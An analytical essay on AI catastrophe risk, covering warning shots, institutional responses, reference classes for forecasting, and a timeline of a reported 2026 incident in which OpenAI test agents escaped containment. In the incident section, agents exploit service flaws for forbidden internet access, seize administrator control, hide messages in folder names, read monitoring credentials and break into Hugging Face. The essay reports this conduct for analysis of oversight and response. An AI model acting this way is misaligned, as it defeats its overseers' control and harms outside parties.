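How much good warning shots do depends partly on what counts as one. Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, defined a warning shot by its effect on a substantial fraction of the people who matter, such as governments and AI researchers, so an incident that everyone ignores doesn't qualify. It is almost obvious that warning shots help under this definition, but not if the term covers any alarming but recoverable incident. Two experts using different definitions could therefore agree about every incident and still disagree about how much warning shots help.

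A misaligned system might also wait to act until it could succeed, even if AI abilities rose gradually. This is more likely if it learns to deceive people and judge its chances before it can take power.

*Preparing for a warning shot* gives reasons to expect earlier and clumsier attempts. A model may act before it is ready if it expects its developer to change its goals soon. Current AI is also very good at some things and poor at others, so a model might overestimate itself or misunderstand an important obstacle. These arguments make some warning more likely, but a model weak enough to fail may do too little damage to alarm anyone.

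In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares suggests that AI might spend a long time at much lower levels of capability, then pass "in a weekend" through the narrow range where a failure is enormous but recoverable. If he is right, small incidents could be common while the large, recoverable ones that might change policy are rare.

Estimating the chance of a warning shot separately, as Nanda wanted, shows how much each person's estimate of catastrophe should depend on how good institutions are. Suppose one person gives a large, recoverable warning a 90% chance and another gives it 5%. Suppose also, for simplicity, that a good response always prevents catastrophe and a poor one never does. If new evidence raises the chance of a good response from 10% to 90%, the first person's estimate of catastrophe falls by 72 percentage points and the second's by only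 4. Soares could therefore accept quite encouraging news about governments and barely change his estimate.

### Whether people would act on a warning

Soares also expected people to waste any warning they got. He imagined a company discovering that its AI was drawing up plans to kill everyone, then retraining it until the plans stopped appearing, even though critics warned that this removed only the visible signs. He thought that after an accident, people could easily say that the system had failed because it was "too stupid" and that a smarter one would be safe.

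Carlsmith replied that the heads of AI companies would react much more strongly if they saw explicit plans for human extinction, though he was less sure about subtler signs. He also pointed out that people are often suspicious of new technology, and that the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 provoked strong reactions despite being far smaller than the disasters he and Soares were discussing. On this view, institutions might restrict AI too much after a modest accident, which would have downsides but would lower the risk.

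*Will there be warning shots?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, takes the opposite view. It describes the response to existing signs of danger as closer to nonexistent than to bad, and argues that a larger shock could lead to minimal or counterproductive measures. On this view, people would have to prepare policies in advance to make good use of a warning.

Institutions have responded well to some past dangers and badly to others. Their response to ozone loss went well. In May 1985, scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol to limit the chemicals responsible. It took effect in January 1989, and governments later tightened it several times. In 2018, scientists found new emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned chemicals, and researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions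 then fell. UN scientists estimated in 2023 that Antarctic ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066.

All five steps worked in this case, including the last, since monitoring caught a violation decades after the agreement. But ozone depletion was also a favourable problem, because a few companies made most of the chemicals, those companies could develop substitutes, and the chemicals couldn't interfere with the people measuring them.

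Soares's example of institutional failure is the handling of research that makes viruses more infectious or deadly. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for some of this work on influenza, SARS and MERS. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and reviewed risky projects case by case instead. Covid-19 began spreading two years later and killed millions of people. In May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began, President Trump ordered new limits on federal funding for dangerous research of this kind.

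That is more than Soares expected if any serious restriction counts, but much less than the lasting worldwide ban he thought wouldn't come. The 2014 pause also shows that a fix can succeed at first and then lapse. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, since AI companies have far more money and influence than the scientists who do this research. However, drug companies produced effective Covid-19 vaccines within a year, so a society that is slow to restrict risky research can still solve a technical problem quickly.

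### The Hugging Face incident, step by step

Readers can judge each step in a recent case from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report. The agents had built their message board in Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages, and also used it to reach the internet.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents get onto the internet through a flaw in Artifactory | Around this time, an OpenAI team sees forbidden internet access and use of the message board |
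| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags agents scanning the internal network | Staff trace the activity to a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that it needn't stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of Artifactory | OpenAI takes the service offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | New restrictions are in place |
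| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through a different flaw and build a new message board | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face fights off the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face reveals the attack publicly | It doesn't know who is responsible |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity and connects it to Hugging Face | OpenAI informs Hugging Face and begins containment |
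| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly | |

OpenAI noticed signs of trouble three times before the Hugging Face breach. In *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) emphasises that the company saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation continue. Reporting worked so badly that more than a month after one team had seen the message board, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know that it existed or why it mattered.

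The decision on 27 June was the clearest missed chance, because people had already linked the alert to the right test two weeks before the attack. On 5 July they acted quickly and easily shut the service down, but that fix lasted only until the day after testing resumed. The agents found a flaw that OpenAI didn't know about and hid their messages in folder names instead of files.

The early failures may have made the later ones more likely. The research agents that rebuilt the message board were trained while the first board and the unintended internet access were available, so they may have learned to look for both. If so, missing a warning in May wasted time and also helped produce a model that was harder to contain in July, so chances to correct a problem aren't always independent.

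Hugging Face stopped the attack before OpenAI knew about it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face did this two days after detecting the attack, with help from an openly available Chinese AI model. This somewhat supports Aschenbrenner's expectation that people will use other AI to defend themselves.

The two companies took longer to work out what had happened. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that on 16 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack without realising that its own agents were behind it. It realised this four days later, when it asked for help cancelling some stolen Hugging Face credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

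The agents had also got further into OpenAI's own systems than its outside victims could have known. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors in the company's security monitoring tool. The article gives no sign that they used these credentials to stop the tool from detecting them. But a system trying to avoid detection could have found them very useful, and the monitoring might then have failed along with the barriers it was supposed to watch.

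*The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page OpenAI has updated since July, explains that the company first saw the attack mainly as a security issue but later concluded that models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. This change matters for the response because fixing a flaw in one service does little about a model's tendency to look for other flaws.

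### What companies and governments did next

Hugging Face published a detailed account before OpenAI did, a contrast Forlini (2026) described on 29 July in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI's 37-page report followed on 26 August, together with the investigation by METR and Redwood Research. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI had asked the two organisations to cover only 7 to 13 July. This excluded the warnings in May and June and the week it took OpenAI to connect the attack to its own agents. Outsiders therefore depend mostly on OpenAI's account of the decisions that reveal the most about its institutions.

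The company has since made changes that took substantial resources. Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the incident a complete mistake and said the company had temporarily moved a quarter of its production engineers to safety work. On 18 November, OpenAI announced that it now monitors its models in most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involves tools. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models.

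A pause is stronger evidence of good judgement than a promise, because the company loses time while competitors continue. How much it lowers the risk depends on what happens during it and who decides when it ends. If OpenAI resumes once it has fixed the known flaws, it may only repeat what it did on 7 July. The fix would be more likely to last if the pause ended after outside experts had tried and failed to get past the new safeguards.

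Altman also defended releasing AI gradually and learning from real use, which he considers the only known way to make it safe. His colleague Greg Brockman argued that finishing a system in isolation from the real world and then switching it on would be far more frightening. Their view is close to Carlsmith's picture of developers learning from many limited deployments. Soares and Yudkowsky would object that gradual release works only while every failure is small enough to recover from.

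Governments have been slower. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, nearly four months after the company disclosed the attack. The state claims that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous technology without enough safeguards or monitoring, and that the attack was only one of 80 known incidents (Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during tests, but made only 27 public (SGGP, *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, citing NBC News).

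OpenAI rejects the state's description and says every major AI company has identified the same problem. No court has yet tested the state's allegations. If the numbers are right, the public had heard of at most about a third of the cases, so anyone judging the company's record from published incidents saw only a small and perhaps unrepresentative part of it.

Stix and colleagues describe California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, which includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that leading developers should identify, respond to and report. A duty to report helps with only one of the five steps, because it gives officials information but doesn't ensure that they can understand it quickly or order a company to stop.

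The European Union has had the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose AI models since August 2026, the month after the attack, but Constantin reports that those rules may not cover the model OpenAI blames, an internal research prototype that it didn't intend to release. If regulators can act only once a company puts a model on the market, they will miss misaligned systems that do their damage inside the company or escape from it. Developers may also have their most capable models for months before releasing them, so the rules could fail to cover the systems that matter most.

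### Two readings of the same record

An optimist can point out that nobody died and that Hugging Face defended itself within days. On the scale that Stix and colleagues use, the attack looks like a deviation, the mildest degree of loss of control, because the harm fell well short of a national emergency. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and argues that the safeguards on its released products would have flagged the attack. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during tests, so one company's disclosure may have encouraged others.

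In November, Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe at "close to zero", according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). His estimate is of overall risk, not of the risk if misaligned AI is deployed. Exame adds that it is a personal judgement, and that measuring containment failures doesn't provide a rate for future catastrophes. Still, Delangue evidently didn't see the attack on his company as a reason for much greater concern.

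A pessimist can cite the same dates. OpenAI is one of the best-funded AI companies, and its staff saw the problem weeks in advance, but the attack still happened. Staff restarted the tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. Brockman said it was new for the company to think about safety, security and alignment in this way, and called it a major cultural change. If that change began only after an attack on another company, a pessimist might ask what would have happened had the first serious failure been much worse.

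The invented figures for the five steps give a rough idea of how far these events should change someone's view. The optimist gave people a 95% chance of deciding to act, and the pessimist gave 40%. OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June, then shut the service down on 5 July. A failure to act followed by a decision to act has about a 5% chance on the optimist's figures and a 24% chance on the pessimist's, which makes it about five times as likely on the pessimist's figures.

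That is probably too strong, for two reasons. People are studying this incident because it went wrong, and if staff had stopped the test on 27 June, hardly anyone would have heard of it. OpenAI calls the attack the most severe activity of its kind that it has found, so most of its other cases must have ended with less harm. The staff also thought they were running a routine test. They might have been far more careful with a system they knew could do enormous damage, although they might equally have failed to recognise the danger.

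Future events could give clearer evidence of which view is right. Another escape would count heavily against the optimist if it happened in much the same way after OpenAI had introduced its new monitoring, and staff again saw the signs and let the agents continue. Evidence in the California case that the company had hidden serious incidents would weaken the optimist's confidence in reporting. Ending a pause early because a competitor had released a better model would also count against the optimist's view.

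The pessimist's view would look weaker if developers repeatedly caught escapes within hours, stopped the work, told outsiders, and kept valuable models on hold while rivals moved ahead. A law that let inspectors see internal models and stop dangerous tests would also count against it, if officials used the law. Changing Soares's mind would take different evidence, since he doubts that large but recoverable failures will happen. The best evidence against him would be a system that came close to overpowering its developers and still failed, because it would show that the range in which such failures occur, which he considers narrow, is wide enough for a system to land in.

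None of the 2026 incidents involved a system that could resist the response. The agents got around barriers to pass their tests, but OpenAI could still take servers offline and cancel credentials. The incidents therefore provide a good deal of evidence about noticing, reporting and deciding, some about how long a fix lasts, and very little about whether people would have the power to act. Someone who thinks people have only a 10% chance of being able to stop a much more capable system can't put the chance of a successful response above 10%, however well people perform the other four steps.

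## Historical comparisons and the lack of a reference class

Nobody has had to stop an AI system that could resist, so there is no record of how often people succeed. Some forecasters look instead to older events that seem similar, such as conquests or the arrival of a new species. Some kinds of events almost never led to disaster and others often did, so forecasters who choose different comparisons can have estimates that differ by orders of magnitude before they consider any evidence about AI itself.

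### Starting from a base rate

Suppose a city wants to know whether its new tram line will open late. If 60 of the last 100 tram lines opened late, a forecaster can start at 60%, the base rate, and then adjust for whatever is unusual about this line. The 100 earlier lines are the reference class. The adjustment multiplies the odds by the strength of the evidence:

new odds = starting odds × (chance of the evidence if the outcome is coming ÷ chance of the evidence if it isn't)

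A 60% chance of delay means odds of 3 to 2. If punctual lines are twice as likely as late ones to have an experienced contractor, and this line has one, the odds of delay fall to 3 to 4, or a 43% chance. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff's 2023 attempt to apply this method to AI, cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's observation that the best forecasters typically begin with a base rate and then adjust it.

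Hájek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that every event belongs to many classes, and its probability can change with the class we choose. The tram line is also a project in this city and a project that began in a recession, and each class may have its own rate of delay. The projects in a narrower class resemble the tram line more closely, but there are fewer of them, and the narrowest class contains only the tram line itself, which hasn't opened yet.

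Hájek argues that the other main accounts of probability have their own versions of the reference class problem, which philosophers usually treat as a problem for people who define probability as a frequency. These accounts include the one that treats a probability as a person's degree of confidence. Devanesan (2023) argues in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* that a doctor who calls a probability "my confidence about this patient" still has to decide which objective considerations should shape it. An expert who says that 25% is simply how worried they feel about AI has to make the same kind of decision.

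In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue that statistical methods can reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes many predictions at once. They distinguish this from estimating a single individual probability, as a forecaster of AI catastrophe must.

Estimates of the risk from AI can depend heavily on the choice of reference class. Humans are a mammal species, and a typical mammal species has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of dying out each year, or 0.005% over 50 years. Humans may also soon be large animals facing a more intelligent newcomer, as the megafauna (the largest land animals) were when humans arrived. About half of all megafauna species died out shortly afterward. Both comparisons are reasonable, but the rates differ by a factor of 10,000.

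Shared evidence doesn't close a gap like this. Suppose one person starts at 0.005% and another at 50%, and both learn something that is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The first moves to 0.05% and the second to 91%. Both have adjusted correctly, but the second person's odds are still about 20,000 times the first's. They will agree only if they find evidence about which reference class fits AI better.

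### Six possible comparisons

The table compares six kinds of past event with the deployment of a misaligned AI.

| Past events | What matches | What doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| New technologies | AI is a technology, and people feared some earlier ones too | Earlier technologies had no goals and couldn't work against their makers |
| Extinctions of mammal species | Humans are mammals | Most species died out from natural causes and couldn't plan for the danger |
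| Arrivals of a more intelligent species | The newcomer wants resources and doesn't share the goals of the animals already there | No animal designed humans, tested them or could switch them off |
| Conquests by better-armed societies | A small group with better tools can defeat a much larger one | Conquerors were human, wanted people's labour and often spread deadly diseases |
| Coups | Plotters often work inside the institutions they attack and hide their plans | Plotters need other people to obey them, and can lose power later |
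| Industrial accidents | Companies run dangerous systems under commercial pressure and miss warnings | A factory doesn't hide its faults or resist the people shutting it down |

Conquests show that a small force can defeat a much larger one. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa with fewer than 200 men, although disease and civil war had already weakened the empire, and local allies later helped the Spanish. But people easily forget the conquests that failed. Norse settlers, for example, reached Newfoundland about a thousand years ago with iron weapons and soon left. Most conquered peoples survived, so conquest is a better comparison for disempowerment than for extinction.

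Coups have a usable success rate. Political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, of which about half succeeded. The count excludes plots that the authorities broke up early or the plotters abandoned. Plotters tend to act when they expect to win, as a patient misaligned system might. Taking power is also much easier than keeping it forever. Unlike people living under a military government, a disempowered humanity would have lost the chance to overthrow its rulers.

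Industrial accidents resemble what has happened with AI so far. Staff at OpenAI saw warnings and let a risky test continue, much as managers have done before many accidents. However, even the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people, didn't become more dangerous as workers tried to contain it.

Some of these comparisons bear on the overall risk and others on the conditional estimate. Most new technologies and factories do roughly what their makers intended, so disaster rates among them are closer to an overall risk. Coup attempts happen only when somebody is trying to seize power, so their success rate is closer to the chance of catastrophe given misaligned deployment. The arrival of humans is also close to the conditional case, because humans never aimed to protect the welfare of mammoths. Some of the gap between experts could therefore come from comparing AI in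 general with one kind of event and misaligned AI with another.

### Freitas-Groff's estimates

Freitas-Groff turned comparisons like these into priors, meaning starting estimates that people should then adjust. For each reference class, he estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, the share of humanity's present resources that AI would come to control, or both. He considered including the disappearance of indigenous peoples and their languages, but decided that much of it came from absorption into other societies, which isn't like extinction.

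The table gives his results for the first 50 years of superhuman AGI. The averages are ordinary weighted means.

| Class | Extinction, average | Extinction, range | AI control of resources, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable species | 6.7% | 0 to 67% | near 0 to 50% |
| Past inventions | 3.9% | 0.6% to 6.3% | 1.3% to 18% |
| Product defects | 2.3% | near 0 to 59% | – |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 0 to 0.1% | 34% to 69% |
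| Other extinction threats | 0.005% | 0 to 0.06% | – |
| Governments and corporations | – | – | 5% to 50% |

For the reference class of more capable species, Freitas-Groff began with the 50% of megafauna species that died out after humans arrived. He then allowed for humans being exceptional, since he knew of no extinctions caused by the other great apes. Dividing 50% by the eight great ape species gives 6.25%, and dividing by about 450 primate species gives 0.11%. He also included invasive mammals, which bring new abilities to an ecosystem without being more generally intelligent. Each mammal predator that people introduced to an island raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points.

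Humans took thousands of years to cause these extinctions, so he had to estimate how many AI could cause in 50. He gave half the weight to AI moving at the pace of a biological species, which would cause almost no extinctions in that time. He gave the other half to AI whose progress depends on how many computations it performs, and he expected such AI to get through the equivalent of human history within the 50 years.

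**Past inventions.** He listed inventions that people at the time might reasonably have expected to end humanity. None did, but a short run of good luck doesn't prove that the risk is zero. He used a standard statistical starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, which averages 50% before any data. After n threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimate is

1 / (2n + 2)

The same history gives an estimate of 5% if similar inventions count as one category (n = 9) and 0.6% if each invention counts separately (n is about 80). Freitas-Groff thinks the method gives something like an upper limit, because it ignores the hundreds of thousands of years that humans have survived.

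The record of past inventions also can't rule out a high risk. If each of the nine categories had carried a 40% chance of extinction, humanity would still have had about a 1% chance of surviving them all. Counting survivals has a further problem, because nobody would be left to record an extinction.

The reference class of other extinction threats includes asteroids, exploding stars and biological weapons, for which researchers have made risk estimates with some basis in data. The highest estimate, about 1 in 90,000 a year, is for bioterrorism, and comes from extrapolating the pattern in the death tolls of past attacks to one that kills eight billion people. Freitas-Groff expects this class to give too low a number for AI, because killing everyone by accident is very hard, but a system with goals might do it on purpose.

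He gave little weight to the reference classes of product defects and AI systems so far. The 59% for product defects is the share of car models that manufacturers recall within 50 years, and a recall is much less severe than a catastrophe. For AI, he fitted curves to the few deaths in a database of AI incidents and extrapolated them to eight billion deaths, although none of the curves passed a statistical test of fit.

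He treats governments and corporations as more intelligent than any individual because they combine many people's minds. They can also control a lot of resources. US government spending, for example, is about 44% of the country's economic output. The comparison with AI is loose because people run these organisations and willingly hand over many of the resources.

Across all the classes, his priors for extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, more than three orders of magnitude. With the same classes and weights, the average varies more than 100-fold, from about 0.03% to 4%, depending on the type of average. For AI control of resources, the priors range from 5% to 60%, and the averages from about 16% to 26%.

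All of these figures are conditional on superhuman AGI existing, but none is conditional on it being misaligned. As a rough conversion, if half the worlds with superhuman AGI contain a misaligned deployment, and all the extinctions happen in those worlds, the averages double to about 0.06% and 8%. This conversion matters much less than the choice of class, unless misaligned deployment is very unlikely. If it happened in only a tenth of the worlds with superhuman AGI, the 4% would become 40%.

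The figures for control also aren't estimates of catastrophe, because AI could run much of the economy on people's behalf and leave them better off. Freitas-Groff expects the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent disempowerment, to lie between his figures for extinction and his figures for control. Those figures are so far apart that two people using his work could differ by an order of magnitude or more simply because only one of them counts disempowerment as a catastrophe.

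Critics of the method complain of "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's comparison with one it prefers. Yudkowsky objects that people use base rates to end a conversation by dismissing any argument that a new case is different. Freitas-Groff replies that a base rate should start the conversation. Even when people can't agree on a class, he thinks it helps to see which ones they need to reach a high or low estimate. In his exercise, only the record of humans and megafauna gives a chance of extinction well above 50%, and several classes give less than 0.1%.

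### Where the two sides of the debate began

People on each side of the debate over AI risk seem to start from different comparisons. In its two-month study, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the sceptics relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid human extinction unlikely. The worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. If that is the right comparison, humanity's prospects are poor once AI becomes much more capable than people.

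The worried participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future. Much of the case that AI is unlike earlier technologies is theoretical, so a sceptic who distrusts theory will stay close to a low base rate. This may partly explain why weeks of discussion hardly changed the groups' medians.

Someone who is unsure which comparison fits should average the estimates, weighting each by the chance that its comparison is the right one. Suppose the slow-change comparison gives a 0.005% chance of catastrophe and the species comparison gives 50%. A person who thinks there is only a 1% chance that the species comparison is right should estimate about 0.5%. To stay at 0.1%, they would have to put that chance at about 0.2%, and it is hard to be that sure an analogy is wrong.

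Sceptics can answer that 50% is the wrong number to take from the species comparison. Freitas-Groff's adjustment for all primates gives only 0.11%, which many sceptics could accept. The choice between these figures depends mainly on whether humans are an exception among intelligent species or the only example that counts. Freitas-Groff sees a case for both views. Most intelligent animals haven't wiped out anything, but humans are the most intelligent species so far, and people worry about AI because it might be more intelligent still.

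Freitas-Groff puts megafauna losses at 62–80% in Australia and the Americas, where people appeared suddenly, but at only 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia. Researchers still disagree about how much a changing climate contributed. If sudden arrival explains the difference, it supports the view that a misaligned system would be less dangerous if AI abilities grew gradually. But even then, gradual arrival reduced the losses only about fourfold, which is small compared with the gaps between expert estimates.

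### Whether anyone should give a number

Since no reference class fits well, some people conclude that experts should stop giving probabilities, or at least that governments should ignore those probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) call such figures speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". They accept that governments can't always wait for concrete evidence of an existential risk, because by then it may be too late. But governments also have to set priorities, and they spend little time on some risks, such as alien invasion.

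Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a forecast. The first is to count similar past events, as insurers do with car crashes, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count. The second is to calculate from theory, as astronomers do when they use the laws of physics to predict an asteroid's path, but there is no comparable theory of how AI and society will behave. The third is personal judgement, which deserves trust if the forecaster has a good record on similar questions. They argue that nobody can have such a record for rare or unique events.

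Waiting until 2100 would do little to show which forecasts were better. If an existential catastrophe had happened by then, nobody would be around to compare them. If none had happened, someone who had put the risk at 0.1% would have given that outcome a 99.9% chance, and someone who had put it at 25% would have given it a 75% chance. The outcome would therefore favour the first forecaster by a factor of only 1.3, even though their estimates differed 250-fold.

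Hickman (2024) replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for such events are useful in general and can be useful for policy. Hickman, who works at the forecasting website Metaculus, points out that probabilities let people see who predicts AI progress well, and that officials can use them alongside scenarios and written predictions. Probabilities help more with questions that resolve in the next few years than with the chance of catastrophe after a misaligned deployment.

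Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, want numbers for more practical reasons. Numbers make it easier to compare dangers and weigh the cost of safeguards, and they show which step in a chain of events most needs attention. Analysts can also attach a margin of error to an estimate and revise it when new data arrive. Touzet and colleagues warn that people give too much weight to figures that look precise, and they recommend combining estimates with fixed safety requirements, as the nuclear and aviation industries do.

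Another reply is that governments have to act on some estimate, even if they never state one. Suppose a plan for shutting down escaped AI systems costs $10 billion and would have a one in ten chance of preventing a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion. The plan is worth its price if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1%, so a government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as though the chance is lower than that. The unreliability of the estimates also makes a confident claim that the risk is tiny as hard to defend as a confident claim that it is large.

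Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. If the $10 billion plan also prevented enough ordinary cyberattacks to pay for itself, people could support it without agreeing on the chance of catastrophe. This approach works well for cheap or widely useful measures, but it doesn't settle the argument over a policy such as a ten-year halt to AI development, which would be very expensive and worth it mainly if the risk of catastrophe were substantial.

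### Belief and plausibility

Lohn would keep using numbers but ask experts for the three described earlier, which are evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance, and which add up to one. Belief is the evidence for catastrophe. Plausibility is one minus the evidence against it, which equals belief plus ignorance. In Lohn's example, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses someone of murder. The jury then has 80% belief in the person's guilt but no evidence of their innocence, because an unreliable witness might still have named the right person.

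A stated probability of 25% can describe very different states of mind:

| Evidence for, evidence against, ignorance | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% |

Suppose one expert claims to know everything relevant and considers catastrophe fairly unlikely, while another knows almost nothing but has slightly more evidence against catastrophe than for it. An official might respond to the first by preparing for a known risk and to the second by paying for research. Someone might also say "25% probability" when they mean 25% belief in catastrophe, no evidence against it, and 75% ignorance.

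**Combining two experts.** Lohn's appendix takes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. In one version, both are also certain about the rest, so their views are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying each part of one view by each part of the other gives four results:

| | Second expert: catastrophe (0.2) | Second expert: no catastrophe (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| First expert: catastrophe (0.15) | 0.03 | 0.12 |
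| First expert: no catastrophe (0.85) | 0.17 | 0.68 |

The experts agree on catastrophe in the 0.03 cell and on safety in the 0.68 cell. They conflict in the other two cells, which add up to 0.29. Dempster's rule discards those two cells and rescales the rest, so belief in catastrophe is 0.03 divided by 0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the 0.29 as ignorance, so belief in catastrophe is 3% and plausibility is 3% plus 29%, or 32%.

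If the remaining 85% and 80% instead reflected the experts' ignorance, both rules would give a belief of 32% and a plausibility of 100%. The same two estimates, 15% and 20%, can therefore lead to a belief of 3% or 32%, depending on what the experts meant by the remainder.

The 4.2% result also implicitly assumes a base rate of 50%. Both experts' figures count as evidence against catastrophe when measured from that starting point, so the combined estimate is lower than either. If both experts had instead started from Freitas-Groff's 4% and independently found evidence that raised their estimates to 15% and 20%, their combined estimate should be about 51%. Using the method this way still requires choosing a starting point, which brings back the reference class problem.

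Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, but experts on AI risk have mostly read the same arguments. Lohn suggests a different method for such cases that gives a result between the two original views.

Lohn's questions could remove whatever part of the gap between estimates comes from people using "probability" to mean different things. Nobody knows how large that part is, because nobody has asked both sides these questions in a study. It probably isn't most of the gap, because the groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate could explain each other's arguments well and still disagreed about how the world works.

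The method describes the rest of the disagreement more precisely but doesn't resolve it. In Lohn's example of how the two groups might have reached 0.1% and 25%, both have a belief of 0.05%. Plausibility is 50% for the sceptics and 99.85% for the worried group, only a twofold difference. But the sceptics claim 333 times as much evidence against catastrophe as the worried group does. Arguing about that evidence could be more useful than arguing about two percentages, and the two groups could perhaps change each other's minds.

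Lohn accepts that belief and plausibility are as hard to estimate as probabilities, and that experts have had less practice estimating them. His main aim is to communicate risk better. An official deciding on the $10 billion plan would still have to choose how much weight to give the ignorance between 0.05% and 99.85%, and sceptics and worried experts would probably give different advice.
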